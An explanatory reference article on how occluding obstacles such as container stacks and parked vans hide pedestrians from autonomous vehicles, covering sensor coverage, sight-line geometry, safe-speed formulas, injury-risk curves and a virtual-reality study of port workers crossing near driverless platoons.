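# Hidden Pedestrians: How Blocked Lines of Sight Affect Detection and Safe Speed in Autonomous Vehicles

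## What is a perception blind spot, and how does an obstacle create one?

A perception blind spot is any part of a vehicle's surroundings that its sensors cannot observe at a given moment. It forms when an obstacle or the vehicle's own body blocks the sensors' view, much as either can block a human driver's. Pedestrians are the hardest case because a person fits behind almost any roadside object and can reach the lane in a step or two.

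A driverless truck is moving down a lane in a container port, and a worker on foot is about to cross from behind the last container of a stack. The day is clear and every sensor works, but the containers block the sensors' view of the worker until the worker steps past the corner. This blocking of a line of sight is called occlusion, and the object that blocks it, here the container stack, is the occluder. The clearance is the sideways distance between the edge of the container stack and the side of the passing truck. The truck's perception stack (the sensors and software that detect and follow whatever is around the vehicle) passes its results to a planner, the software that chooses path and speed.

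Scenes like this occur in working ports. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (Che, Wong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Dutch terminal where driverless yard tractors ran among pedestrians in 2022, and similar mixed traffic at the Chinese ports of Meishan and Mawan. It also cites British figures in which transport accounts for over 30% of port accidents, and says these often involve workers struck in cargo yards where large objects limit the view.

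*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines the occluded area more exactly, as the part of the map around the vehicle that remains after removing everything the sensors can observe and the space that known objects fill. This area may be empty or hold a person, and the map alone is not enough to tell which. The definition also includes places where no sensor points. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, use a narrower definition, in which a road user is occluded only if they are within sensor range but a building or another vehicle is in the way.

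### Obstacles, bad weather and the vehicle's own body

Fog, heavy rain and darkness can also keep a truck's cameras from picking out a worker. Che and colleagues call this loss of visibility global and symmetric, because it shortens the view in every direction, for the worker as well as the vehicle. They call the loss caused by a container stack local and asymmetric. The stack blocks one sector of the view and leaves the rest as sharp as before, so a truck can have a hundred metres of clear lane ahead while no sensor can reach a person two metres to the side of that lane. Fog makes all the measurements worse together, so the vehicle can slow down in response. A stack causes no such general decline, but the sensors detect the stack itself very well, so a planner can treat large objects beside the lane as possible hiding places.

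The line of sight runs both ways. If no straight line joins the sensor and the worker's eyes, neither has the other in view. (The truck is big and the worker is not, so the worker may catch sight of a bumper before any sensor has a line to the worker.)

An occluder may be static, like the container stack or a parked van, or moving, like a truck in the next lane. The area hidden behind a static occluder changes only when the vehicle moves, and the change is easy to calculate. The area hidden by a moving occluder moves with it and can cover a person who was in full view a moment earlier. Papers use the word "static" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for blind spots caused by the vehicle's own structure, such as a windscreen pillar, and use "dynamic" for those caused by other road users, while other papers apply "static" to obstacles such as a container stack.

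A pedestrian is partially occluded when some of the body is visible and fully occluded when none of it is. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) compares the labels in several image collections that researchers use to test pedestrian detectors, and finds no common scale for the degree of occlusion. Some collections use verbal descriptions, and others use percentage bands such as 1–40% and 41–80% hidden. People in a crowd also hide one another, and a single body hides parts of itself, which most of the labelling schemes ignore. In the street video of the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, more than 70% of pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame, according to *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022).

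The vehicle's own body can also block the view, as the A-pillar, the post between the windscreen and the front door, does for drivers. In *Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, Jagtap and Jermakian (2025) used blind-zone data for 20 vehicles to simulate pedestrians crossing near them. The vehicles went straight, left or right at 15 to 25 km/h, and the pedestrians walked at 0.8 to 1.8 m/s. The blind zones covered between 242 and 478 m². Left turns were the worst, with pedestrians approaching from the driver's side spending an average of 1.7 seconds in the blind zone, compared with 0.8 seconds for those from the passenger's side. Pedestrians stayed hidden longer when the vehicle was slow and they walked fast. The area of the blind zone did not predict the total time a pedestrian stayed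 hidden. Pillar dimensions, speed and the turning path all affected that time.

Crash records fit the simulation reasonably well. In the preprint *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, Hu and Cicchino (2025) measured the driver-side blind zone as a share of a quarter circle with an 18 m radius at the vehicle's left front corner. In the journal version, Hu and Cicchino (2026) found that the odds of a pedestrian crash happening in a left turn, relative to one with the vehicle going straight, were 75.3% higher for vehicles with more than 30% of that area hidden than for vehicles with 20% or less hidden. They found no significant link for right turns.

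A driverless vehicle can carry its sensors outside the windscreen pillars that block a human driver's view, but its bodywork still hides the ground close by. Engineers look for such gaps at the design stage. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) overlays the detection areas of all the sensors on a car and defines a blind spot as any area that no sensor covers at any height. It checks separately for low objects at 0.1 m above the ground. Articulated trucks have much larger blind spots than cars. In the *TruckV2X* simulations by Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), a tractor and trailer hid over 70% of the area within 30 m during a 90-degree turn, as the trailer swung across the view. An ordinary car hid less than 30%.

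### What it takes to register a person

A camera is a passive sensor that collects the light a person reflects, so it needs daylight, street lamps or headlights, and some contrast between the person and the background. It records colour and texture, which software can use to tell a worker in a bright vest from a bollard. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that cameras work poorly in darkness and direct sun.

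Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which produces a cloud of points at measured distances. Because it supplies its own light, darkness makes almost no difference. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, drove the same cars past four roadside lidars by day and by night, and the number of points on the cars typically differed by less than 4%. However, enough pulses must hit the target. Cui and colleagues set 40 points as the minimum for determining an object's position and outline, and small road users drop to that minimum at shorter distances. A bicycle at about 20 m returned roughly as many points as a car at 40 m.

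Radar uses radio waves. Waymo (2026), the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, says its radar tracks distance, velocity and size in all lighting and weather. But radar points are sparse, and *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) reports that they describe an object's contours poorly. Radar may therefore detect a moving object without showing that it is a person.

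Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable, because each makes up for the others' weaknesses. That is a good argument for fog and darkness, but it does not apply to the container stack, because steel blocks visible light, laser pulses and automotive radar. A finer sensor of the same kind does not help much either. In another part of their trials, Cui and colleagues had a car pass behind a stationary vehicle and compared lidars with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams. The car reappeared at almost the same place for all four, with a spread of about half a metre. The lidars with more beams recorded more points on the car while it was partly visible, but the obstacle still determined where the shadow ended.

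An autonomous vehicle turns sensor data into braking or steering through a sequence of steps. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists them as sensing, perception, behaviour prediction, planning and control. Within perception, detection finds a person in a single image or scan, and tracking links detections across scans to estimate the person's direction and walking speed. Prediction extends that movement a few seconds ahead, and the planner picks a path and speed that avoid the person's predicted path. A single model can handle several of these steps. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, plus an independent layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

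Each step has to wait for the one before, which delays the vehicle's response when a worker comes round a corner. A lidar that scans ten times a second needs at least two scans, a tenth of a second apart, to measure how fast the person is walking. Tracking is more useful for people who disappear again. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) illustrates this with a driving system called SparseDrive, which dropped a road user from its records once another vehicle hid it, and then planned a path across the place where that road user was about to be. The paper's own system kept an estimate of the hidden road user and left more room. This only works after an earlier sighting, so a truck would have no track of a worker who was already behind the stack when it arrived.

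An empty patch in the lidar data is also ambiguous. Uecker and Zöllner (2024) point out in *Can You See Me Now?* that the patch may be out of the sensor's reach, or there may be nothing there to hit. In simulation, they resolve this by adding a second lidar at random positions around the vehicle, but a truck alone in a port lane has no such second view.

### The sight line past a corner

How much of the space beyond the stack the truck can observe follows from one straight line. Seen from above, the side of the stack runs parallel to the truck's path at a sideways distance *s* from the sensor, and its far corner lies a distance *L* ahead. The last ray to get past the stack grazes that corner, having moved *s* sideways over a length *L*. Its slope is *s*/*L*. Now extend it by *g*, the distance from the corner to the spot where the worker will cross. The ray has gone *L* + *g* forward, so its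 sideways distance there is

(*s*/*L*) × (*L* + *g*) = *s*(1 + *g*/*L*).

A pedestrian nearer to the truck's path than this is in view. One further to the side is still behind the stack.

With *s* = 2 m and a worker crossing 1 m beyond the corner, the limit is at 2.1 m when the sensor is 20 m from the corner and at 2.4 m when it is 5 m away. The stack's edge is at 2 m, so the visible strip behind it widens from 10 cm to 40 cm as the truck drives those 15 m.

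In general, the strip is *sg*/*L* wide, and the same expression gives the distance at which a person comes into view. In the same example, a person half a metre behind the line of the edge comes into view at 4 m, which is less than a vehicle needs to stop from ordinary city speed. The distance *s* is measured from the sensor, so it is larger than the clearance. For a car 2 m wide with its sensor in the middle of the roof, *s* = 2 m means a clearance of 1 m.

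The table shows which factors change the strip. Its figures are original calculations from the formula, assuming flat ground, a straight-sided obstacle too tall to see over, and a sensor and a pedestrian with no width.

| Situation | Vehicle position: 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2 m, worker 1 m beyond the corner | 10 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| Vehicle 1 m further from the stack (*s* = 3 m) | 15 cm | 30 cm | 60 cm |
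| Sensor mounted 2 m further forward | 11 cm | 25 cm | 67 cm |
| Worker crosses 3 m beyond the corner | 30 cm | 60 cm | 120 cm |

Moving the vehicle a metre sideways widens the strip by half at every distance. Moving the sensor forward barely widens it at 20 m and widens it considerably at 5 m, when it may be too late to matter. The largest gain in the table comes when the worker crosses two metres further from the corner, which triples the strip's width.

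A wide vehicle can also reduce the blind spot by carrying sensors on both sides. Xie and colleagues put lidars at both upper front corners of a simulated tractor 3.05 m wide. If this tractor passes a stack with 1 m of clearance, *s* is about 1 m for the lidar nearer the stack and about 4 m for the other. When the lidars are 5 m from the corner and the worker is 1 m beyond it, the nearer lidar covers a strip 20 cm wide and the farther one covers about 80 cm (again an original calculation).

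Raising a sensor, by contrast, helps only when its line of sight clears the top of the obstacle. Shetty and colleagues note that a lidar mounted one foot above a sedan's roof, 68 inches (1.73 m) from the ground, cannot see over a light pickup truck, which averages 76 inches (1.93 m) tall. Once the sensor can see over the obstacle, extra height shortens the shadow behind it. When Cui and colleagues raised a roadside lidar from 1.5 to 2.5 m, the shadow on the ground behind a car shrank from about 10.0 m to 4.6 m. However, the blind ring around the lidar's base grew, because its steepest beam now met the ground 5.40 m away instead of 3.24 m.

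A lidar on a car cannot be mounted both as far forward and as high as possible, because the furthest forward position is the grille, which is low. Uecker and Zöllner simulated the same lidar at the grille and at the top of the windscreen in urban traffic. Within 20 m, it detected small obstacles 49.9% of the time from the grille and 59.1% from the higher position, where other vehicles blocked it less often. Cutting the higher lidar from 128 channels to 32 lowered its detection rate only to 57.5%, so mounting position affected short-range detection far more than resolution did. In a port, containers can block even a high-mounted lidar. One near the top of a 4.2 m tractor can see over a single standard container, which is about 2.6 m tall, but not over a stack of two.

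## How fast can a vehicle pass a blind spot and still avoid a collision?

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a container stack or a parked van, an approaching vehicle can avoid hitting her either by stopping before it reaches her or by passing before she enters its path. A speed is safe if the vehicle can do at least one of these wherever it is when she appears.

### Stopping distance

Some time passes between a person coming into view and the brakes taking effect. This response delay, *t*, costs *v* × *t* metres at speed *v*. The vehicle then slows at a deceleration *a* and needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to come to rest:

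stopping distance = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Speed is squared in the second term because a faster vehicle brakes for longer and covers more ground in each second of braking. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the first term and quadruples the second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car needs 5.5 m to stop from 25 km/h and 17.9 m from 50 km/h.

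Because of the squared term, a car also loses little speed in the first few metres of braking. With the same brakes and delay, a car travelling at 30 km/h when the pedestrian appears stops in 7.5 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h is still doing about 44 km/h after 7.5 m, because it covers 4.2 m during the delay and brakes for only the remaining 3.3 m.

### A speed limit for one blind edge

Suppose a pedestrian walks straight towards the lane at speed *u*, and the vehicle's sensors first detect her at the edge of the obstacle, when the vehicle's front is a distance *d* from the line she is walking along. She reaches the vehicle's path after crossing the clearance *c*, which takes *c*/*u* seconds.

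The vehicle can stop in time if *d* is at least *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*). It can get its front past her line before she arrives if *d* is at most *v*·*c*/*u*. If the first distance is longer than the second, there is a stretch of road between them where the vehicle can do neither, and a pedestrian who appears while it is there will be hit. The stretch disappears when

*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *v*·*c*/*u*

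and dividing by *v* and rearranging gives

*v* ≤ 2*a*(*c*/*u* − *t*).

This limit is an original calculation. It assumes that the pedestrian is invisible until she reaches the edge, has no width and walks at a steady speed, and that the vehicle holds a steady speed until it brakes. She may still walk into the vehicle's side, which no speed limit can prevent because it can happen even when the vehicle is stationary.

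The vehicle also has to choose correctly between braking and keeping its speed. For example, a car is passing at 23 km/h with a clearance of 1.5 m, and a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s appears when the car is 4.5 m from her path. If the car keeps its speed, its front crosses her path after 0.71 seconds, just before she reaches the car's path at 0.75 seconds. If it brakes, it reaches her path after about 0.95 seconds and hits her at roughly 6 km/h.

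The table gives the limit in km/h. The first column of results uses *a* = 7 m/s², *t* = 0.3 s and *u* = 2 m/s (a very brisk walk). The next two columns each change one value. The last column uses the same delay and walking speed as the first but assumes a truck on a wet road that can brake at 4.4 m/s².

| Clearance | Car, dry road | Delay of 0.5 s | Pedestrian at 2.8 m/s | Truck, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
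| 0.6 m | none | none | none | none |
| 1.0 m | 10 | none | 3 | 6 |
| 1.5 m | 23 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| 2.0 m | 35 | 25 | 21 | 22 |
| 3.0 m | 60 | 50 | 39 | 38 |

With 0.6 m of clearance, the car has no safe speed, because the pedestrian crosses that distance in 0.3 seconds, before the brakes take effect. Only a shorter delay or more clearance would help, since stronger brakes would still take effect too late.

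Clearance also has a large effect elsewhere in the table. In the first column, every extra 10 cm raises the limit by about 2.5 km/h, so a car that increases its clearance from 1 m to 1.5 m can more than double its speed. Every extra tenth of a second of delay lowers the limit by 5 km/h.

A delay of 0.3 seconds is optimistic, because the two lidar scans that measure walking speed take 0.1 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds for everything else. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) allows 0.5 seconds. In this paper, driving models learn to imitate a rule-based driver in simulated scenes where pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles at 1.27 to 2.8 m/s. The rule-based driver slows to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before it reaches the parked vehicle and brakes at up to 8 m/s² once a pedestrian appears.

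With those values, the formula allows 4 m/s (14 km/h) only if the pedestrian needs at least 0.75 seconds to reach the vehicle's path. This requires a clearance of at least 1.5 m for someone walking at 2 m/s and 2.1 m for someone running at 2.8 m/s. Luo and colleagues exclude any pedestrian who appears less than 1.1 seconds before the collision, so their rule-based driver is never tested on the cases in which 4 m/s is too fast.

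### The assumptions behind a limit

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derived a speed limit for an automated car passing large parked vehicles. They treat every hidden space big enough for a person as if someone in it, possibly a child, were about to cross. Their model first checks whether that person could step in front of the car before its front has passed. If so, the car must be slow enough to stop in the distance that remains, Δ*s*:

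*v* < √(*t*²*a*² + 2*a*Δ*s*) − *ta*

This is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed. The car recalculates its limit as it approaches, so the limit falls with every metre until a hidden person could no longer get in front of the car. If the person's walking distance stays fixed at the clearance *c*, the lowest limit is 2*a*(*c*/*u* − *t*), the same as for a single blind edge.

Graubohm and colleagues chose values from the literature and deliberately avoided the worst case. The pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s, the figure in the standard ISO 13855. The car brakes at 6.5 m/s², the lower end of what ordinary passenger cars achieve. The delay is one second. They note that classifying and tracking a newly detected person may take 0.4 seconds or less, but the delay also has to cover the time until the brakes respond, and a real car never slows to a new speed limit instantly.

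With these values, a car on a 50 km/h road that passes a recreational vehicle with 1 m of clearance has to start slowing about 20 m before it draws level. The limit then falls below 1 m/s for a short distance. The formula for a single blind edge would give a safe speed of zero here, because the pedestrian needs only 0.63 seconds to cross the 1 m gap. The 2023 limit stays above zero because the model assumes a sensor on the car's front corner that can observe a widening strip, so anyone still hidden must be standing further back.

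In a harder simulation, a car 2.1 m wide passed three recreational vehicles on a 30 km/h street with 0.325 m to spare. The lowest limit on its speed was 0.46 m/s, well below walking pace. The car averaged 10 km/h while passing the vehicles, and the whole stretch took 29.1 seconds, up from 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden people. When the researchers assumed a very slow response, black ice and sprinting pedestrians, the stretch took 76 seconds and the lowest limit fell to 0.0064 m/s.

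The simulated car brakes almost to a standstill at every large vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues call this extremely uncomfortable and do not present it as a good way to drive. Newer planners try to slow earlier and more smoothly. The one in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), for example, reduces speed ahead of a crest in case a stationary vehicle is hidden behind it. Graubohm's simulated car also does not avoid every collision. Children can run at 10 km/h, nearly twice the assumed walking speed, and a car on a winter road may brake at less than 1 m/s². A child may also jump out of one of the parked vehicles.

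Graubohm and colleagues mainly want developers to state the assumed values in the vehicle's design and safety argument, where outsiders can trace a given speed back to them and object. Human drivers choose their own speed and have to defend it after a crash, but a developer chooses for a whole fleet. A developer who writes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s into the software decides in advance that the fleet will not be able to stop for some running children.

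This is persuasive because the assumptions greatly change the answer. At a clearance of 1.5 m, a developer who assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds would calculate a maximum safe speed of 23 km/h, while one who assumes 0.5 seconds would calculate 13 km/h. Both could truthfully claim that their cars slow down for hidden pedestrians.

### What the strict rule would do to traffic

Parked cars often stand a few metres apart, and each gap can hide someone. A vehicle that obeys the strict limit has no room to speed up between gaps, so it must drive the whole street at the speed allowed at a single edge. That speed is 10 km/h with 1 m of clearance and the favourable values in the table. A 500 m street would take three minutes, compared with one minute at 30 km/h. If the delay is half a second, no speed is safe at that clearance.

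Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua rejected the strict rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The paper argues that assuming the worst about every hidden space leads to "over defensive, non natural driving". According to a Mobileye document that Graubohm and colleagues quote, if a hidden person might run as fast as is humanly possible, a car would have to pass parked cars at less than 1 m/s, even from 5 m away. The formula for one blind edge gives the same result, because a sprinter at 10 m/s covers 5 m in half a second, the entire delay that RSS uses in its pedestrian examples.

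Under RSS, the car plans for the worst case, excluding situations that RSS defines as unreasonable. One of these is a hidden pedestrian jumping into the road, so the car may assume this will not happen. If it does, the car must respond as soon as the pedestrian is visible.

That keeps traffic moving, but it mainly settles who is responsible. A child who runs out from behind a van is in the same danger whether or not the rules class that behavior as unreasonable. Graubohm and colleagues also find the RSS documents hard to reconcile with each other. Mobileye's document describes slowing for every hidden space as too defensive, yet it clears the car of responsibility only if the car's average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. By their reading, a car might have to pass at under 10 km/h to meet that condition, which is close to the strict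 rule.

Human drivers rely on a similar assumption. Graubohm and colleagues describe a German legal principle of trust, under which drivers need not expect people on the pavement to run into the road. The principle covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgment. A planner cannot tell whether someone it has not detected is covered, so it would have to assume that a person hidden behind a parked van is a child, or accept that it may be treating a child as an adult.

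### Allowing a slow collision

Another way to relax the rule is to allow collisions at speeds unlikely to cause serious harm. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimates injury risk from 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. The cases were weighted to correct for the excess of severe injuries in crash databases. The risk of a serious or fatal injury reached 10% at an impact speed of 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. Road-safety researchers often treat the 10% point as the highest "safe" crash speed.

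The risk rises quickly above that point. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), which summarises the same research, a pedestrian hit at 32 km/h has an 18% chance of serious injury and a 1% chance of dying. At 56 km/h, those chances rise to 67% and 19%. Reducing the impact speed from 48 to 40 km/h cuts the risk of serious injury from 50% to 32%.

All these figures refer to the speed at impact, after any braking. The worst moment for a pedestrian to appear is when the vehicle is just too far away to pass ahead of her. If it brakes then, it hits her at a speed *w* given by

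*w*² = *v*(*v* − *v*₀),

where *v*₀ is the strict limit. A planner that tolerates contact at up to *w* can therefore drive faster than *v*₀. The next table, another original calculation, shows by how much in km/h, for a car with a delay of 0.3 s and a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s.

| Clearance | No contact | Contact at up to 10 km/h | Contact at up to 24 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | none | 10 | 24 |
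| 1.0 m | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| 1.5 m | 23 | 26 | 38 |
| 2.0 m | 35 | 38 | 47 |

With a clearance of 1 m, the 10% benchmark allows 30 km/h, already a common limit on residential streets in Europe. At that speed, a pedestrian who steps out from a row of vans at the worst moment has a one-in-ten chance of serious injury. A car travelling at 50 km/h would hit the pedestrian at about 45 km/h, and Monfort and Mueller's published formula gives a risk of about 43%.

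Even the benchmark tolerates a good deal of harm. At 24 km/h the same study's formula gives a 29% chance of at least a moderate injury, such as a broken bone or concussion. At 10 km/h it gives about 12% for moderate and 3% for serious injuries. (The low end of the curve is only a rough guide, since the formula returns a serious-injury risk of about 1% for a vehicle that is standing still.)

Monfort and Mueller also left out everyone under 16, because a child's height changes where a vehicle strikes the body. This is a large gap here, since children fit into smaller hiding places than adults and are more likely to run out without looking. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues included children in their study of German crash records, *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, and found that they had a higher risk of injury than young adults. The oldest pedestrians had the highest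 risk of serious injury. A speed that meets the 10% benchmark for the average person in the American data may therefore fail to meet it for children and the oldest pedestrians.

The height of a passenger vehicle makes little difference at these speeds. The risk reaches 10% at 25 km/h for a car of median height and at 23 km/h for a pickup, although by 56 km/h it is 52% for the car and 91% for the pickup. Schubert and colleagues found, however, that heavy trucks and buses were more likely than passenger vehicles to cause serious injuries at low speed. The underside of the vehicle caused 20% of pedestrians' most severe injuries in collisions with heavy vehicles, compared with 6% for passenger vehicles. The sample included only 87 frontal strikes by heavy vehicles, but being run over is dangerous even at walking pace. The column that allows no contact is therefore the sensible one for a truck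 in a container port. It gives a speed of about 14 km/h on a wet surface with 1.5 m of clearance.

### Weighing the probability

Most parked vans have nobody behind them. A probability-weighted speed limit accounts for this by multiplying the chance that someone steps out by the chance that the vehicle hits them and the chance that the impact injures them. The vehicle then slows most where people are likely to appear, such as outside a school, and less beside an empty verge.

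In *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas*, Andersson and Hellring (2025) describe a program that places phantom pedestrians and vehicles where a map suggests real ones could be, then estimates the probability that each would reach a given patch of road within a set time. They warn that unrealistic phantoms make a vehicle overcautious, and that driving unexpectedly slowly can itself cause accidents.

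The first number in the multiplication is the hard one to establish. Graubohm and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the remaining risk without knowing how often pedestrians enter the lane from hidden places in the area where the vehicle operates. Suppose, for illustration, that someone steps out at the worst moment once in every 100,000 passes. At 30 km/h with a metre of clearance, the one-in-ten injury risk then gives one serious injury per million passes. A single driver might never make that many passes, but a large fleet could make them in a day, and would then seriously injure an average of one person a day. If pedestrians stepped out a hundred times less often, the fleet would seriously injure about three or four people a year.

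A probability-weighted limit is still more practical for ordinary streets, because the strict rule mostly slows vehicles at gaps where no one is hidden. But it requires measurements of how often pedestrians emerge, and it should not use a citywide average where children are common. It also does not settle how many injuries are acceptable, which is not an engineering question.

Developers and their critics disagree about who should decide how much risk to tolerate. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* proposes that the industry and standards bodies agree on the values in its formulas, "likely facilitated by regulators". Graubohm and colleagues think that developers lack the competence to decide which collisions a vehicle need not avoid, and call for a public debate. The second position is stronger, because a company gains from faster trips while pedestrians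 carry the risk. Developers know best how quickly their vehicles respond and brake, and they should publish those figures. But a public authority that answers to pedestrians as well as passengers should set the tolerated risk, ideally before a crash makes the question urgent, as one did in Santa Monica in January 2026.

A road authority also controls the clearance, which a developer does not. Graubohm and colleagues suggest changing the street so that people cannot step out of a hidden space directly beside the lane. If removing a row of parking widens the clearance from 1 m to 2 m, the strict limit, which allows no collision, rises from 10 to 35 km/h for a car on a dry road.

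## What do stacked containers do to pedestrians' waiting times and safety margins?

The speed limits above assume that a pedestrian walks into the lane at a steady pace, regardless of traffic. Most people are more careful when they cannot see what is coming. A port worker behind a container stack might let several trucks pass while waiting for a bigger gap. If this caution were strong enough, it would make up for the blocked view, and the truck's speed would matter less.

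In a simulated port, Che and colleagues found that participants waited longer when containers blocked the view, but crossed with less time to spare. The evidence is fairly good for the longer waits and weaker for the smaller margin. The smaller margin may also be partly due to how the researchers programmed the vehicles.

### The experiment

Thirty-three people aged 20 to 28 from a university community took part in the experiment. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and used handheld controllers to move through a model of a container port. They had to cross a 10 m wide road with containers stacked along it. A platoon (a line of vehicles travelling together) of 11 identical driverless vehicles, with ten gaps between them, came past at constant speed. Participants had to let the first vehicle pass before they crossed.

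The gaps lasted 3, 4, 3.5, 5, 4.5, 6, 5.5, 7, 6.5 and 8 seconds, in that order. They generally grew longer, but after most increases the next gap was half a second shorter, so someone who turned down a gap might get a shorter one next.

Every participant crossed in the same eight scenarios, in random order, which gives 264 crossings in all. The scenarios varied five things:

- the weather (clear, rain or fog)
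- the time of day (day or night)
- whether a container stack blocked the view at the crossing point
- the size of the vehicles (5 m long and 2 m wide, or 9.5 m long and 4 m wide)
- whether the participant had a deadline of 40 seconds, with a visible countdown and a sound every ten seconds.

Researchers often use virtual reality to study how pedestrians interact with autonomous vehicles. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, found 31 such experiments from 2010 to 2020. They note that simulators are cheap and flexible, and that participants are not at risk of being hit by a vehicle.

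Che and colleagues measured four time intervals. Waiting time runs from when a person intends to cross until they step onto the road, and crossing time runs from that step until they reach the far side. The accepted gap is the time between the two vehicles the person chooses to cross between. Post-encroachment time (PET) runs from when the pedestrian leaves the conflict point, where their path meets the vehicle's, until the next vehicle reaches it. If a worker clears that point two seconds before the truck gets there, the PET is two seconds.

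PET measures how a crossing turned out, which depends not only on the gap the pedestrian chose but also on when they set off, how fast they moved and whether the vehicle braked. A careful pedestrian can therefore accept a long gap and still have a close call.

### Longer waits and smaller margins

The main analysis used a generalized linear mixed model for each measure, which estimates the effect of one condition while holding the others constant and accounts for some people being consistently slower or more cautious than others. The table gives the coefficients, with *p*-values in brackets. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the condition had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

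| Measure | Containers | Fog | Large vehicles | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 0.249 (0.005) | 0.060 (0.620) | 0.055 (0.585) | −0.152 (0.020) |
| Accepted gap | 0.025 (0.301) | 0.091 (0.005) | 0.114 (<0.001) | −0.135 (<0.001) |
| Crossing time | 0.005 (0.915) | 0.003 (0.959) | −0.106 (0.067) | −0.022 (0.533) |
| PET | −0.492 (0.043) | 0.371 (0.229) | −0.449 (0.098) | −0.163 (0.335) |

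The figure of 0.249 is probably on a logarithmic scale rather than in seconds. The paper does not state the link function, the setting that determines a model's scale, so readers have to infer it. In the waiting-time model, participants' typical waits differ by a standard deviation of 0.28. If that were in seconds, everyone would have waited almost exactly the same time, which is hard to believe when the gaps opened at least three seconds apart. On a logarithmic scale, it means that typical waits differed by about 30%. Accepted gaps show the same pattern.

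PET seems more likely to have been modeled in seconds than on a logarithmic scale. Its model has a coefficient of 1.032 for women, which would mean about one second more margin than men had if the scale is seconds, or nearly three times as much margin if it is logarithmic.

On that reading, containers lengthened waits by about 28%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 53%. They cut PET by about half a second, and the interval runs from 0.015 seconds, which is next to nothing, to 0.969 seconds. A vehicle at 25 km/h covers 3.5 m in half a second. (If PET is on a logarithmic scale after all, the cut is 39%.)

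Participants waited longer at crossings with containers, but the containers had no clear effect on the average gap they accepted. The interval for that effect runs from 2% smaller to 7% larger, so a big increase is unlikely. In a simpler analysis of one factor at a time, participants rated crossings with containers as significantly more dangerous, more likely to end in an accident and more likely to cause severe injury.

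In the mixed models, containers lengthened the wait, while darkness, bad weather and large vehicles increased the gap pedestrians accepted. No single condition did both, although Che and colleagues still write in the journal version's abstract that low visibility, partial occlusion and larger vehicles prompted people "to wait longer and accept larger gaps".

### How a longer wait can leave less time

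The margin at the end of a crossing depends on four quantities:

PET = *G* − *e* − *k* + *b*

Here *G* is the accepted gap and *e* is the time the pedestrian lets pass after the gap opens before stepping out. The time she then needs to clear the conflict point is *k*, and *b* is any extra time the next vehicle takes to arrive because it brakes. (This breakdown is original to this reference.)

Suppose a worker takes a six-second gap, steps out half a second after it opens and needs three seconds to clear the conflict point. If the next truck does not brake, she has 2.5 seconds to spare. If a container makes her hesitate for another half second, that extra wait uses up part of the same gap and leaves her only 2 seconds to spare.

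A pedestrian can also hesitate so long that she misses a gap. In this platoon, the five-second gap opened 10.5 seconds after the first vehicle passed, not counting the time each vehicle took to go by. The next gap opened five seconds later and lasted 4.5 seconds. Anyone who missed the five-second gap and took the next one waited about 50% longer and had half a second less to cross.

Missed gaps cannot explain the average result, however, because accepted gaps did not get shorter when containers were present. Crossing times did not change either, so a larger *k* is unlikely. The remaining explanations are late starts and the vehicles' behaviour. Che and colleagues favour the explanation that pedestrians and vehicles stay hidden from each other until the last moment, so both have less time to react. This is plausible, but the paper does not report how far into each gap people set off or how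 often the vehicles braked, so it is unclear how much of the lost half second came from the pedestrians.

### Fog, large vehicles and deadlines

Participants accepted gaps about 10% longer in fog than in clear weather. Rain added about 13% and darkness about 7%. Neither waiting times nor post-encroachment time (PET) changed significantly in any of these conditions.

In Che and colleagues' one-factor analysis, fog increases PET and containers reduce it, a contrast they emphasize. The fog effect is no longer significant (*p* = 0.229) in the mixed model, which takes the other conditions into account. The contrast in accepted gaps is better supported, since people chose longer gaps in fog but not beside containers.

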